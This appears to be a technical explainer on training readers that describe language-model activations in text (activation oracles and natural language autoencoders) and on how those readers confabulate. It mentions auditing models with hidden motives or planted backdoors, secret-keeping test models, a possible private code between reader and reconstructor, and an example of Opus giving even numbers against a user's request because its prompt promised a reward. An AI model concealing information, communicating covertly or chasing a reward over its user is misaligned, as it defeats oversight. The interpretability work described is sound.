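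In one procedure, activation patching, researchers run the target model on "Paris is the capital of", replace an activation with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes and to what. In another, they delete a hint from a multiple-choice question and record whether the target changes its answer. The labels are records of what the target did, so they don't depend on anyone's idea of how the model thinks.

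In the apples problem, a developer could take an activation from a version in which Tom starts with 10 apples, insert it into the original run and record whether the answer changes from 10 to 14. A reader that predicts the outcome has learned something about what the activation does. But the label doesn't include 5 or 7, and either order of operations gives 14, so the reader gets no practice describing the intermediate steps.

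The third procedure produces descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and these labels are less reliable. The researchers scored descriptions by how well they predict where a feature is active. The trained readers' descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels they had learned from (45.1 against 43.3), which the researchers attribute to errors in the labels. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding about 45,000 similar descriptions, which cost roughly $1,000 to generate, to their own training mixture. The added data made little difference to results on the auditing tests, and they left it out.

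The researchers also asked whether a model explains its own internals better than another model can explain them. They trained several readers to describe the internals of the same target, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reader | Match with reference descriptions of new features | How well descriptions of full activations predict activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
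| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a mapping fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| SelfIE, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 43.3 |

All scores are out of 100. The copy of the target beat Qwen and the much larger Llama, but its close relatives did about as well. This suggests that the advantage comes from having similar activations, and that the reader doesn't need special knowledge of itself. Fitting a mapping between the large Llama's activations and the target's before training raised the Llama's score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8, which supports this explanation. The benefit of training can also be narrow. The readers had trained only on features, and on full activations the trained Qwen did worse than the untrained SelfIE.

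For the experimental labels, the researchers compared two trained readers of Qwen3-8B, Qwen itself and Llama. Qwen predicted the exact outcome of patching 64% of the time, and Llama 54%. When the experiment removed a hint, Qwen's accuracy was 83% and Llama's was 58%. Before training, Qwen scored only 5% on patching and 9% on hint removal, so the skill came from training even though the model was predicting its own behaviour.

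### Scoring well without the activation

A reader can answer a question correctly by reading the target's knowledge from the activation, by recovering the input text, or by using its own knowledge of the world. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests whether the usual benchmarks distinguish these three cases. "Privileged" information is information that a person can get only by looking inside the target.

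The test compares the reader with an input-only baseline, an ordinary copy of the reader that gets the question and the target's input as text, but no activation. If the baseline scores as well as the reader, a high score on that benchmark is no evidence that the reader needed the target's internals. The researchers applied this test to six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, which earlier work had used as evidence that readers were effective.

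| Model | Latent Interpretation Tuning | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

On average, the trained reader did no better than the baseline, which used only the text, though it did beat the baseline in some cases. With Llama, for example, it got 84% of the athletes' sports right, against 76% for the baseline. Pan and colleagues had reported a 38-point lead over Patchscopes on questions of this kind. Training does produce a better reader than patching, but the lead doesn't show that the reader was reporting the target's knowledge, because the same model can answer these questions from the text.

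To rule out the other explanations, the researchers needed facts found only in the target. They built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people, each with a country, a sport, a board game and a favourite food, drink and kind of music. They fine-tuned a target on these people's biographies, then gave the reader activations from prompts that didn't state the facts.

In the first version of the data, the attributes fit what someone might guess from the name, and the trained reader got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. The reader's answers then matched the original attributes better than the ones the target model had learned, so it was apparently basing its answers on the names. On a third version with made-up attributes, the reader got nothing right in any category.

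The researchers then fine-tuned the reader on the invented facts too, and its average accuracy across the six categories rose to 24%. But when they gave this reader activations from an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on the facts, it averaged 27%. A faithful reader would have scored zero, because those activations didn't contain the facts. This is the most damaging result in the study, because the reader's correct answers came from its own training and not from the model it was supposed to read.

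### The replies

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA and got a better result. On the open models, an untrained reader found about 5% of the attributes and the fully trained one found about 14%. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. An attribute often belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so guessing popular answers would probably not reach 14%.

They also argue that the test may be harder than it looks. Their fine-tuned targets correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the people, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, which is close to chance. So the activations may not have held the facts in a robust form. Oddly, for two of the model families, the readers did better on the yes-or-no questions than the targets themselves.

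Pan and colleagues accept that their reader may hallucinate, but they don't think it does so often. They argue that a reader that was making things up couldn't score so well, but this argument is weak because the input-only baseline scored just as well with no activation to read. Their better evidence comes from using the reader to steer the target. They worked out how the target's activations would have to change for the reader to give a chosen answer, then trained the target in that direction. A target steered towards loving the Golden Gate Bridge mentioned it in nearly every reply. The reader's answers therefore depend on features of the activation that affect what the target does, but its answer about any particular unaltered activation could still be false.

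The two sides disagree less than it seems. The reader's own knowledge and the text it recovers can account for most of the high scores on the older benchmarks. Results on Taboo and the rebuilt PersonaQA show that readers can also extract information that only the target has, though with low accuracy.

### Oracles in ordinary use

Researchers who tried the released oracles on other tasks had similar trouble. In one test, similar to the apples problem, Qwen3-32B answered arithmetic questions without writing any steps, and the oracle tried to predict the answer from the activations. The oracle repeatedly guessed "10" and "12", even when the correct answer was −8,369. About half of its answers to questions about reasoning problems were too vague to check.

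The same researchers also collected identical snippets of the target's reasoning from complete problems and from problems with a vital number missing. The target's internal state should have differed between the two, so only the activations could distinguish them. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions of a snippet in 53 of 54 cases. It did better when the researchers steered the target very slightly towards talking like a pirate, and detected the change before another model could find any sign of it in the text.

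Some of the failures came from how people asked. The Qwen oracle tends to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, and small changes in wording can move its accuracy by 20 percentage points. On one test of whether the target was flattering the user, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. But when researchers ranked cases by how strongly the oracle leaned towards "yes", a flattering case outranked an honest one 83% of the time. The oracle could partly distinguish the two, but its cut-off between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

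Another team then replaced the training data because they suspected that the LatentQA questions taught the reader to guess. Many of those questions asked about details of the prompt that the activation might not hold. In the new data, a separate model splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question has to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. This requirement is meant to exclude questions that an input-only baseline could easily answer. The team also trained on text that the target had written, supplied activations from several neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the strength of the inserted vector.

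They released their tests as AObench, which covers invention, vagueness and sensitivity to the activation, as well as tasks such as predicting numbers. The new oracle was much less vague and invented somewhat less, but was only marginally more capable. Asking the same question repeatedly improved reliability more. On Taboo, with a single well-chosen activation, the oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. When the team accepted an answer only if at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but about four fifths of the cases were left without an answer. Agreement would be weaker evidence of a right answer on the arithmetic questions, where the oracle kept repeating the same wrong numbers.

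### When to use this objective

The main reason to train a reader this way is flexibility. Anthropic hopes an oracle can act as a probe "on demand", so that a researcher can write down the property that interests her instead of collecting labels and fitting a new classifier. If she already has plenty of labels for one property, an ordinary probe is usually the better choice. It takes almost no compute to run, whereas an oracle has to generate several tokens for every question. In the AObench work, oracles could match probes on narrow tasks but never clearly beat them.

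A probe is also less likely than an oracle to add conclusions of its own. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion itself. An oracle trained to guess nationality might combine the clues itself and report the conclusion as the target's own. Karvonen and colleagues add that their oracles were not trained to express uncertainty and often answer when they have little evidence.

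Questioning the target directly is sometimes enough. Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracle on a film description containing three false details. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of them correctly, but follow-up questions to the target worked about as well. An oracle is more useful where the target withholds information or can't report it, as in the Taboo game, and where researchers can first test the oracle on models whose secrets they planted. They should run the input-only baseline on the same questions, and check that the oracle stops giving the answer when its activations come from a model without the secret.

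The hardest case for this objective is an auditor who doesn't know what she is looking for. An oracle answers only the question it is given, and Anthropic warns that its answers will not cover everything of interest in an activation. The auditor can ask an open question, such as what the model is thinking about, but she will have no known answer to check the reply against.

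## Training a reader by reconstructing the activation

An auditor who asks an oracle an open question has nothing to check its reply against. Reconstruction training instead checks the reader's text against the activation itself. The reader writes a text about the activation, a second network called the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation, and the developers score the text by how close the result is to the original. They can compute this score for any activation without knowing what it represents. A reader and a reconstructor trained together this way form a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

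Several researchers had the idea independently. In their paper's acknowledgements, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with proposing a similar design, called a Consistency Lens, in 2023. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented Anthropic's version as a member of the company's fellows programme, and Roger advised the project early on. Meanwhile, Chalnev trained a smaller system that he called cycle-consistent activation oracles, after the principle in machine translation that a sentence translated into another language and back should come out roughly as it started. Anthropic's team learned of his work only while writing up their own, which they published in May 2026.

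### The loss and the score

Let h be an activation, z the explanation that the reader writes about it, and AR(z) the activation that the reconstructor produces from z. The loss is

L = average over activations and explanations of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1.

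A raw loss is hard to judge, so they report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares it with the loss from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose, using invented but realistic figures, that guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 (the baseline variance) and that the NLA's mean error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the independent developer ceselder, reports an FVE of 53% at a reward of −0.210, which implies a baseline variance of about 0.45.

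The same developer warns against comparing FVE across target models, because their baselines differ. For activations of length 1, the baseline equals 1 − ‖h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. If a model's activations all point in roughly the same direction, their average is long and the baseline is small. With a baseline of 0.30 instead of 0.50, an error of 0.15 would give an FVE of 0.50 instead of 0.70.

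### From activation to text and back

The reader is a full-sized copy of the target. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector in four or five short snippets of text, and the activation replaces one placeholder token's vector in that prompt. The reader then samples its explanation one token at a time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues multiply the inserted activation by a fixed factor that makes it much longer than an ordinary token's vector. They suspect, though they haven't studied it closely, that a long vector passes through the reader's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. To choose the factor, they scaled the activations to several lengths and fine-tuned readers at each, once with the correct texts and once with texts shuffled among the activations. They picked the length with the biggest gap in final loss between the two, because a reader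 that ignores the activation does equally badly with both. For open models, a simpler method worked reasonably well, which was to set the length to the 75th percentile of the target's activation lengths at that layer. Setting a fixed length discards the activation's original length, as the oracles' scaling does. In informal trials, a learned transformation of the activation worked slightly better than a fixed factor.

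Developers must also choose which layer of the target to read. The NLAs Anthropic evaluated on three Claude models read a layer two thirds of the way up, and the public ones it trained read layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B and layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B. This choice limits what a reader can find. If the target has already doubled the 5 by that layer, the activation may hold only the 10, and even a perfect reader would not mention a 5. In one of Anthropic's audits, a reader trained just below the midpoint wrote about the target's hidden motive, while readers trained at the two-thirds layer did not.

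The reconstructor is also a copy of the target, cut off at the layer the activations come from, because later layers aren't needed to produce an activation there. In *NLA Models*, kitft, the account that hosts the released models, lists 27 billion parameters for the Gemma reader and 19 billion for its reconstructor. The reconstructor gets the explanation inside a short prompt that presents it as a summary of some text, and the reconstruction starts from the model's activation at the last token of that prompt. Šekrst and Geld point out that this is the activation of a model that has read a description, rather than one that has read the original passage. A learned affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, converts the first kind of activation into the second.

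### The warm start

This training can't start from two plain copies of the target, because an untrained reader writes nonsense. In some early runs without preparation, the reconstruction score rose while the text became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, a round of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

This step uses passages of text cut off at random points, along with the target's activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each cut passage and lists the four or five features that would be most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. The last feature must describe the very end of the passage. One passage about Korean history stopped partway through the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's list included the unfinished title, the formal style of a chronicle, and the account of a cabinet meeting that had to follow.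 The reader then learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

Claude never sees the activation. It guesses from the passage alone what a model would be thinking, much as the labellers of the LatentQA data did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces biases they can't identify. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text (about 95% of the passages for the Claude NLAs) instead of conversations, so that Claude would have less reason to speculate about what an assistant was thinking. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings persisted through all the later training.

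The summaries can be ones written for a different model. For the Qwen3.6-27B reader, ceselder reused passages and explanations from an NLA for a smaller Qwen model and computed new activations with the larger one. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* describes a similar warm start for Qwen3.6-27B, in which the reconstructor reached an FVE of about 0.60 on new passages before any reinforcement learning.

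Explanations of one model's activations were enough to recover more than half of the variance in another model's activations. This suggests that much of the information in the explanations is about the passage, which both models had read, although the two models probably also process text in similar ways.

### One training step

After the warm start, reinforcement learning begins. At each step, the software draws a batch of activations, and the reader writes a group of different explanations for each one. Groups of eight are common in reproductions, such as the one for Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which ran for 500 steps with 256 activations in each. The reconstructor turns every explanation into an activation, and the error gives the explanation its reward:

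r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression. Since its output is a list of numbers, calculus shows how to adjust each of its parameters to bring that output closer to the original activation. The reader can't learn this way, because it picks one word or another at each point and the error can't be traced back through the choice. (Chalnev tried to get round this with a smooth approximation of the choice and could not make it work.) The reader learns by a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which compares each explanation with the others in its group:

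advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes explanations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the activation from the apples problem does hold the 5, and the reader writes four explanations with these invented errors:

| Explanation | Error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "A school word problem about apples; the model recalls a similar one and is about to answer" | 0.10 | +1.39 |
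| "Schoolbook arithmetic about fruit, with a number expected next" | 0.14 | +0.28 |
| "Five apples remain and will be doubled" | 0.16 | −0.28 |
| "A recipe that calls for apples" | 0.20 | −1.39 |

The mean error is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.036, so the first explanation has an advantage of 0.05/0.036, or +1.39. It makes a false claim about recalling a similar problem, but it also conveys the schoolbook style and the position in the text, which account for more of the activation. The loss, reward and advantage contain no term for whether an explanation is true. If the 5 makes up 1% of a baseline of 0.50, mentioning it lowers the error by 0.005, which raises the advantage by only about 0.14 here.

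All the words in an explanation share its advantage, so training reinforces the false claim along with the accurate description of the style. Over many steps, a claim that makes no difference to the error should appear about equally often in good and bad explanations, so the effects should roughly cancel and leave the claim about as common as before. Real explanations also run to hundreds of tokens, so they have room for both true and false claims. An explanation that gave both the style and the 5 would beat all four in the table, so the objective favours including the 5, but only weakly.

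Training updates the reconstructor in the same step as the reader, so the scorer changes as the reader does. If the reader often writes "recalls a similar problem" about school exercises, the reconstructor can learn to associate the phrase with activations from school exercises, whatever it ordinarily means. Using the phrase could then start to increase the reader's reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a penalty to keep the text readable. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Andreas and colleagues also used to compare beliefs, to measure how far the reader has drifted from its warm-started version. If the reader gives a word a probability of 0.9 and the warm-started version gave it 0.3, that word adds ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10, to the estimate. The software multiplies the total by a small coefficient, 0.01 in ceselder's run, and training lowers the result along with the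 reconstruction error. The penalty discourages gibberish, but it does not favour true sentences over equally fluent false ones.

Developers also adjust the reward in other ways. The settings in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) include a length penalty and a reward of −2 for any output that lacks a properly marked explanation. Anthropic's team used the negative logarithm of the error as the reward, which would change the advantages in the table to +1.49, +0.15, −0.38 and −1.27. They had added the logarithm because Gemma produces a few unusually long activations with huge errors, but it was no longer needed for this once they scaled all activations to length 1. In informal experiments, training without the logarithm was slower but gave much better writing at the same FVE.

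### What training achieves

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain of the same size takes many more steps than the last. For Qwen3.6-27B, FVE was 65.7% after 10 steps, 72.6% after 100 and 77.5% after 590, a rise of six to seven points for each tenfold increase in steps. If the trend held, reaching 90% would take about 60 to 100 times as many steps as reaching 77.5% did.

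Better reconstruction is only useful if the text also becomes more informative. To check whether it does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information they expected an activation to encode, such as a user's gender or occupation when the context reveals it. Another model read the explanations and tried to recover the information. Scores rose during training on all five tests for the three Claude models, but some gains were small. On the classification test, the Opus 4.6 reader improved only from 83% to 86%, so most of its accuracy came from the warm start. The information that the other model couldn't recover may not have been in the chosen activation, or it may be hard to put into words.

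The Opus 4.6 reader did best on four of the five tests even though its FVE was the lowest of the three throughout. The targets and training budgets differed, so we can't conclude much about which reader was better, but the result is a good reason not to rank readers of different models by FVE. The team also acknowledges that a language model given the original prompt would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore can't show that a reader reports anything beyond the prompt, and the older oracle benchmarks have the same limitation.

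A further experiment casts some doubt on how much reinforcement learning teaches a reader about activations in general. The team took the Opus 4.6 reader at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version on the LatentQA questions. All four made better oracles than a plain copy of Opus fine-tuned the same way. But they didn't improve steadily with more reconstruction training, and the version from just after the warm start sometimes beat the later ones. Readers first trained to reproduce the words before an activation were often as good and took less compute to train.

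The compute needed to train and run NLAs is a serious obstacle. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours excluding the warm start, to raise FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Training an activation oracle for a model about a third of the size takes around 10 hours on one chip. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the reader writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Reading a 10,000-token transcript in full at one layer would produce about five million tokens. Anthropic's team considers full readings of longer transcripts impractical, so auditors have to choose which parts to read.

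*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an NLA trained on one model works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss of FVE, so each version may not need its own NLA. Anthropic trains most of its NLAs on early versions of a Claude model and has seen good transfer to related versions, though it has not studied this carefully.

### Chalnev's retrieval test and the linear probes

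Chalnev's results show more directly what a text can leave out while still allowing the activation to be reconstructed well. He used activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. For the warm start, he trained on about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and nearby-word prediction instead of summaries. He then ran 4,000 steps of GRPO with four descriptions per activation, each up to 128 tokens, and a penalty for drifting from the original Qwen.

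His reward was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The reward reached around 0.8. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an error of 0.40. With the invented baseline of 0.50, the FVE would be 0.20. His model's baseline may have been quite different, but a cosine of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that the text captured 80% of the activation.

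To test whether the descriptions were specific, Chalnev described 1,000 activations, turned each description back into an activation and looked for the nearest match among the originals. The nearest match was correct 95.7% of the time, and the correct one was among the nearest five 99.1% of the time. But picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about ten yes-or-no distinctions, which the topic and style of a passage can easily supply. Chalnev concluded that the result mostly confirmed that the cycle from activation to text and back worked. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites this result as the earliest evidence that text trained on this objective can identify an activation without describing it.

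He then compared the descriptions with linear probes on six yes-or-no classification tasks. GPT-5 answered each question from the description, which was marked to show the words the reconstructor had relied on most. The table gives accuracy for activations at the last token.

| Question about the text | Linear probe | Description read by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
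| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe was more accurate every time, and also when Chalnev averaged over all token positions. The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because it trains on labels for the property being tested, while the reader isn't given the property in advance. Still, the probe's accuracy shows that the activation contained information that the description often failed to convey. The gap was smallest for topic. For language, descriptions were no better than chance until he retrained the system with multilingual text, which raised accuracy to 78.5%. A probe also recovered digits of arithmetic answers that the descriptions got wrong.

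### Using the reconstructor to change the model

Besides scoring explanations, the reconstructor can help a researcher edit the target's activations. With an NLA, she can try to swap the 5 in the apples problem for a 7 without knowing how the activation encodes either number. She changes "five" to "seven" in the explanation, runs both versions through the reconstructor, and adds the difference between the two resulting vectors to the target's activation.

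Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and at the line break, before Opus 4.6 had written the second line, the explanations mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They edited the explanations, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and the carrots with cheese, then added the resulting difference to the activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is good evidence that the rabbit in the explanation corresponded to something Opus was using.

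But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A second experiment makes it less likely that the added vector just promotes the word "mouse". Opus had been giving even numbers to a user who asked for odd ones, because its prompt indicated a reward for even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the difference, Opus gave odd numbers much more often, though the edit mentioned no particular number. But that behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

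These tests take the same form as the swap in the Dallas experiment but need far less preparation. They still check one claim at a time, after training, and are not used to compute the reward.

### Why researchers use it, and what it leaves open

An NLA's main attraction is that it needs no labels, so developers can train it on activations from any text, including the kinds an auditor will later want to read.

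An NLA also needs no question. Auditors often start with only a vague idea of why a model behaved oddly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they could have thought of the right question in some of their own cases. An oracle asked whether a model believes its user is Russian can guess from the question, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted has no such cue. This advantage is incomplete because the warm start trained the reader to pick out features that help predict the next words, so it may leave out information that the target holds for some other purpose.

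The team also hopes that readers may report honestly on dishonest models, because training rewards a full account of the activation, regardless of what the target model would output. Current readers leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, so their accounts are still some way from complete.

Anthropic treats an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, but acknowledges that this doesn't require the text to be readable or meaningfully connected to the activation. Like an oracle, the reader can add its own conclusions, and nobody can trace a given sentence back to the part of the activation that prompted it. A reader may also be unable to put some of the information in a model into words. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe the phrase that triggers it, even when other tools can detect it.

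A reader could also get a high score with text that explains nothing, either by copying out the prompt or by developing a private code with the reconstructor. Explanations are limited to about 500 tokens, so a reader can't copy a longer passage in full, although readers do sometimes quote sentences from it. The apples problem is short enough to copy in full. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code when they paraphrased explanations and measured the effect on reconstruction, but they think enough training would probably produce one eventually.

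## How a reader comes to write plausible but false text, and how to detect it

Readers often get the subject of a text right and the particulars wrong. Chalnev's reader described activations from a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob. At the word "She", it wrote about Sarah giving away marbles, and at a full stop it gave the number of apples as 5, 6 or 10. Errors like these have several causes, and a test that detects errors from one cause can miss errors from another. Most tests compare the explanation with the prompt, because researchers can read the prompt. These tests can show that the prompt doesn't mention marbles, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning, such as a claim that it is about to double a 5.

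### False details around a true theme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often their reader for Claude Opus 4.6 produces false claims. They ran it on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, pick out the claims it could check against the text and judge each one. Haiku marked 64% of claims about a text's theme as true, but only 28% of claims about a named person or thing and 24% of claims about finer details, such as quotations. Most false claims were still close to the theme. For example, the reader wrote that a passage about Korean historical records referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty, but they report that the passage didn't mention it.

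Error rates are higher for smaller target models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four readers that Anthropic released for open models. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, counted a claim as supported only if the text up to the activation stated or implied it. In a separate test, the judge saw only the explanation and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

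| Target model | Correct continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An explanation can therefore be very informative even when most of its claims are false. One source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". A Qwen reader's explanation correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but then offered three wrong and contradictory names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Someone choosing among ten continuations could do well knowing only that the text was giving a real name. The percentages may also somewhat understate the readers' accuracy, because readers learn to describe what should come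 next, and even a reasonable prediction has no support in the preceding text.

Anthropic's team uses repetition to decide which details to believe. They ran the Opus reader on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final explanation also appeared in the earlier ones. True claims recurred more often than false ones. We would expect this if neighbouring activations share real information while the reader produces new false details each time. But a false claim can also recur if the theme strongly suggests it or if the reader tends to give the same answer, like the oracle that kept answering "10" and "12".

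They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim that fitted the theme worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. False claims can therefore improve the score. For example, the name of the wrong chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history. Both differences were noisy, and the team considers the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

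### Guesses inherited from the warm start

Many invented details probably come from the warm start. Claude's summaries often quote from the passage, and the reader is trained to imitate them from one activation, which may not contain the quoted words. The reader can still lower its loss by learning where a quotation belongs and filling in a likely one.

In a July 2026 study that Lek and colleagues cite, Zhang and Turner changed Claude's summaries to see what would survive reinforcement learning. They trained readers for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, using 20,000 web documents instead of 100,000.

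First they added one sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the reader reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 of its 780 steps. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it gave the reconstructor no information, and it took up part of the 150-token limit.

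Next they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. This was harder to remove, but only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 explanations still mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it. Training is therefore good at removing an irrelevant opinion that Claude happens to put into its summaries.

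It is much worse at removing falsehood. In the third experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to write summaries that were related to the passage but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one reader on these summaries and another on ordinary ones, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge both readers' claims about 1,000 new texts.

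| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two readers reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one wrote about ten times as many true claims as the other. This is the clearest evidence that FVE does not measure truth. The comparison with Opus 4.6 also supports this, since Anthropic's reader for that model made far more true claims with an FVE of only 0.61. However, the result for the two readers comes from one small model, and Zhang and Turner don't know whether it holds for larger ones.

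Part of the explanation is that the false summaries were partly true. Even when told to get everything wrong, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly, and the final token accounts for a large part of the score. The post *some observations about nla explanations* describes a test of the released reader for Gemma-3-12B on 40,000 activations. Almost all the explanations its author read had the same three parts: the kind of document, a quotation with comments, and a description of the current token. Removing the last part raised the reconstruction error far more than removing the other two together. Zhang and Turner also trained a reader on only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

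The paragraph that affects the score most is therefore the least useful to an auditor, who can already see the current token. The three-part format comes from the warm start, because Claude's summaries had to end that way.

The false claims may also have been consistently related to the passages. If Claude tended to invent Portuguese origins for Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn to treat "Portuguese" as a sign of Latin America. Zhang and Turner couldn't say how much of the score came from such patterns.

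### Gist in place of facts

Deleting a claim makes the text shorter as well as less informative. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced each claim with a false alternative instead and left the rest of the explanation alone. He scored reconstructions by their cosine similarity to the original activation, after subtracting the average activation, and rescaled the result:

r̃ = (similarity − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

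A score of 0 is no better than matching reconstructions with the wrong activations, and 1 is perfect. For an explanation z and a copy z′ in which one claim is different, the claim's effect is

Δ = r̃(z) − r̃(z′)

He calls a claim grounded if Δ is above a threshold such as 0.05. For example, if an explanation scores 0.84 with "five apples" and 0.83 with "six apples", Δ is 0.01, so the claim isn't grounded.

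Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims by the released Qwen2.5-7B reader. Its explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded. That share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. The test works only if the edits are precise. One editor model he tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times higher, so he switched to one whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

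The 2% is a lower bound, because reconstruction isn't very sensitive to individual facts. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the method recovered that topic only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed grounded claims at the same rate, which is a crude assumption, the true share would be about 7.5%. Explanations are also repetitive. Anthropic's rabbit explanation mentioned the animal many times, so changing one mention might barely affect the score even if the activation did encode a rabbit.

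The other measurements suggest that the score depends mostly on the gist of the text. An explanation kept 89% of its score when paraphrased and 85% when its function words were masked, but only 4% when its content words were masked. The released reader was also doing more than copying its prompt. Its explanation scored much higher than the start of the original text, which scored 0.27 when Dingeto gave it to the reconstructor. Part of that gap arises because the reconstructor had trained on explanations, but he found that this didn't account for most of it.

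Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activations. A linear probe on a single activation recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and gist with about 18%, after correcting for chance. Dingeto also used the logit lens to look for the true value for each of 316 false claims. The true value was among the top 50 words 0.6% of the time at the layer the reader used and 10.1% of the time at a later one. Reading a later layer might therefore recover some of the missing facts, but not most. An accurate reader would have left out facts that were missing from the activations, but nothing in the training rewards that.

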